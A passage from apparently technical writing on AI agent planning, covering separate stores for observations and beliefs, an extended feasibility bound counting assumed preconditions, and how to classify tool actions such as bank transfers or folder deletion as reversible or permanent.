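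Huang and colleagues' trade-off between failed attempts and model calls belongs in the top row, because a rejected move in their game does almost no harm. A large bank transfer belongs in the bottom row. If the agent can't confirm that the account belongs to the right person, it could send a small amount first and ask the recipient whether it arrived.

A planner that follows these rules still needs separate stores for observations and beliefs. It may carry out several harmless steps based on beliefs, but when it reaches the bank transfer, it has to know which of its entries came from observations.

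Qu's theorem can also be extended to plans that use some beliefs. If *Q* contains the queried facts and *A* the preconditions that the planner assumes without checking, the same proof gives

Pr(π is feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ ε(*p*) − Σ δ(*q*), summed over *p* in *Q* and *q* in *A*,

where δ(*q*) is the chance that an assumed value is wrong, given that the planner has committed. With five queried facts at 2 percent each and one assumption at 5 percent, the bound is 85 percent. Qu's rule is the special case in which *A* is empty. A designer could set a maximum for the second sum, and make it zero for actions with a large permanent loss.

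Someone also has to decide which actions are permanent. If a language model decides case by case, it can wrongly predict that an action is reversible, and the agent will then skip the check. A person can classify each tool in advance, but whether a tool's effects are permanent may depend on the situation. For example, deleting a folder is easy to undo if there is a backup, so the agent has to confirm that the backup exists before treating the deletion as reversible.
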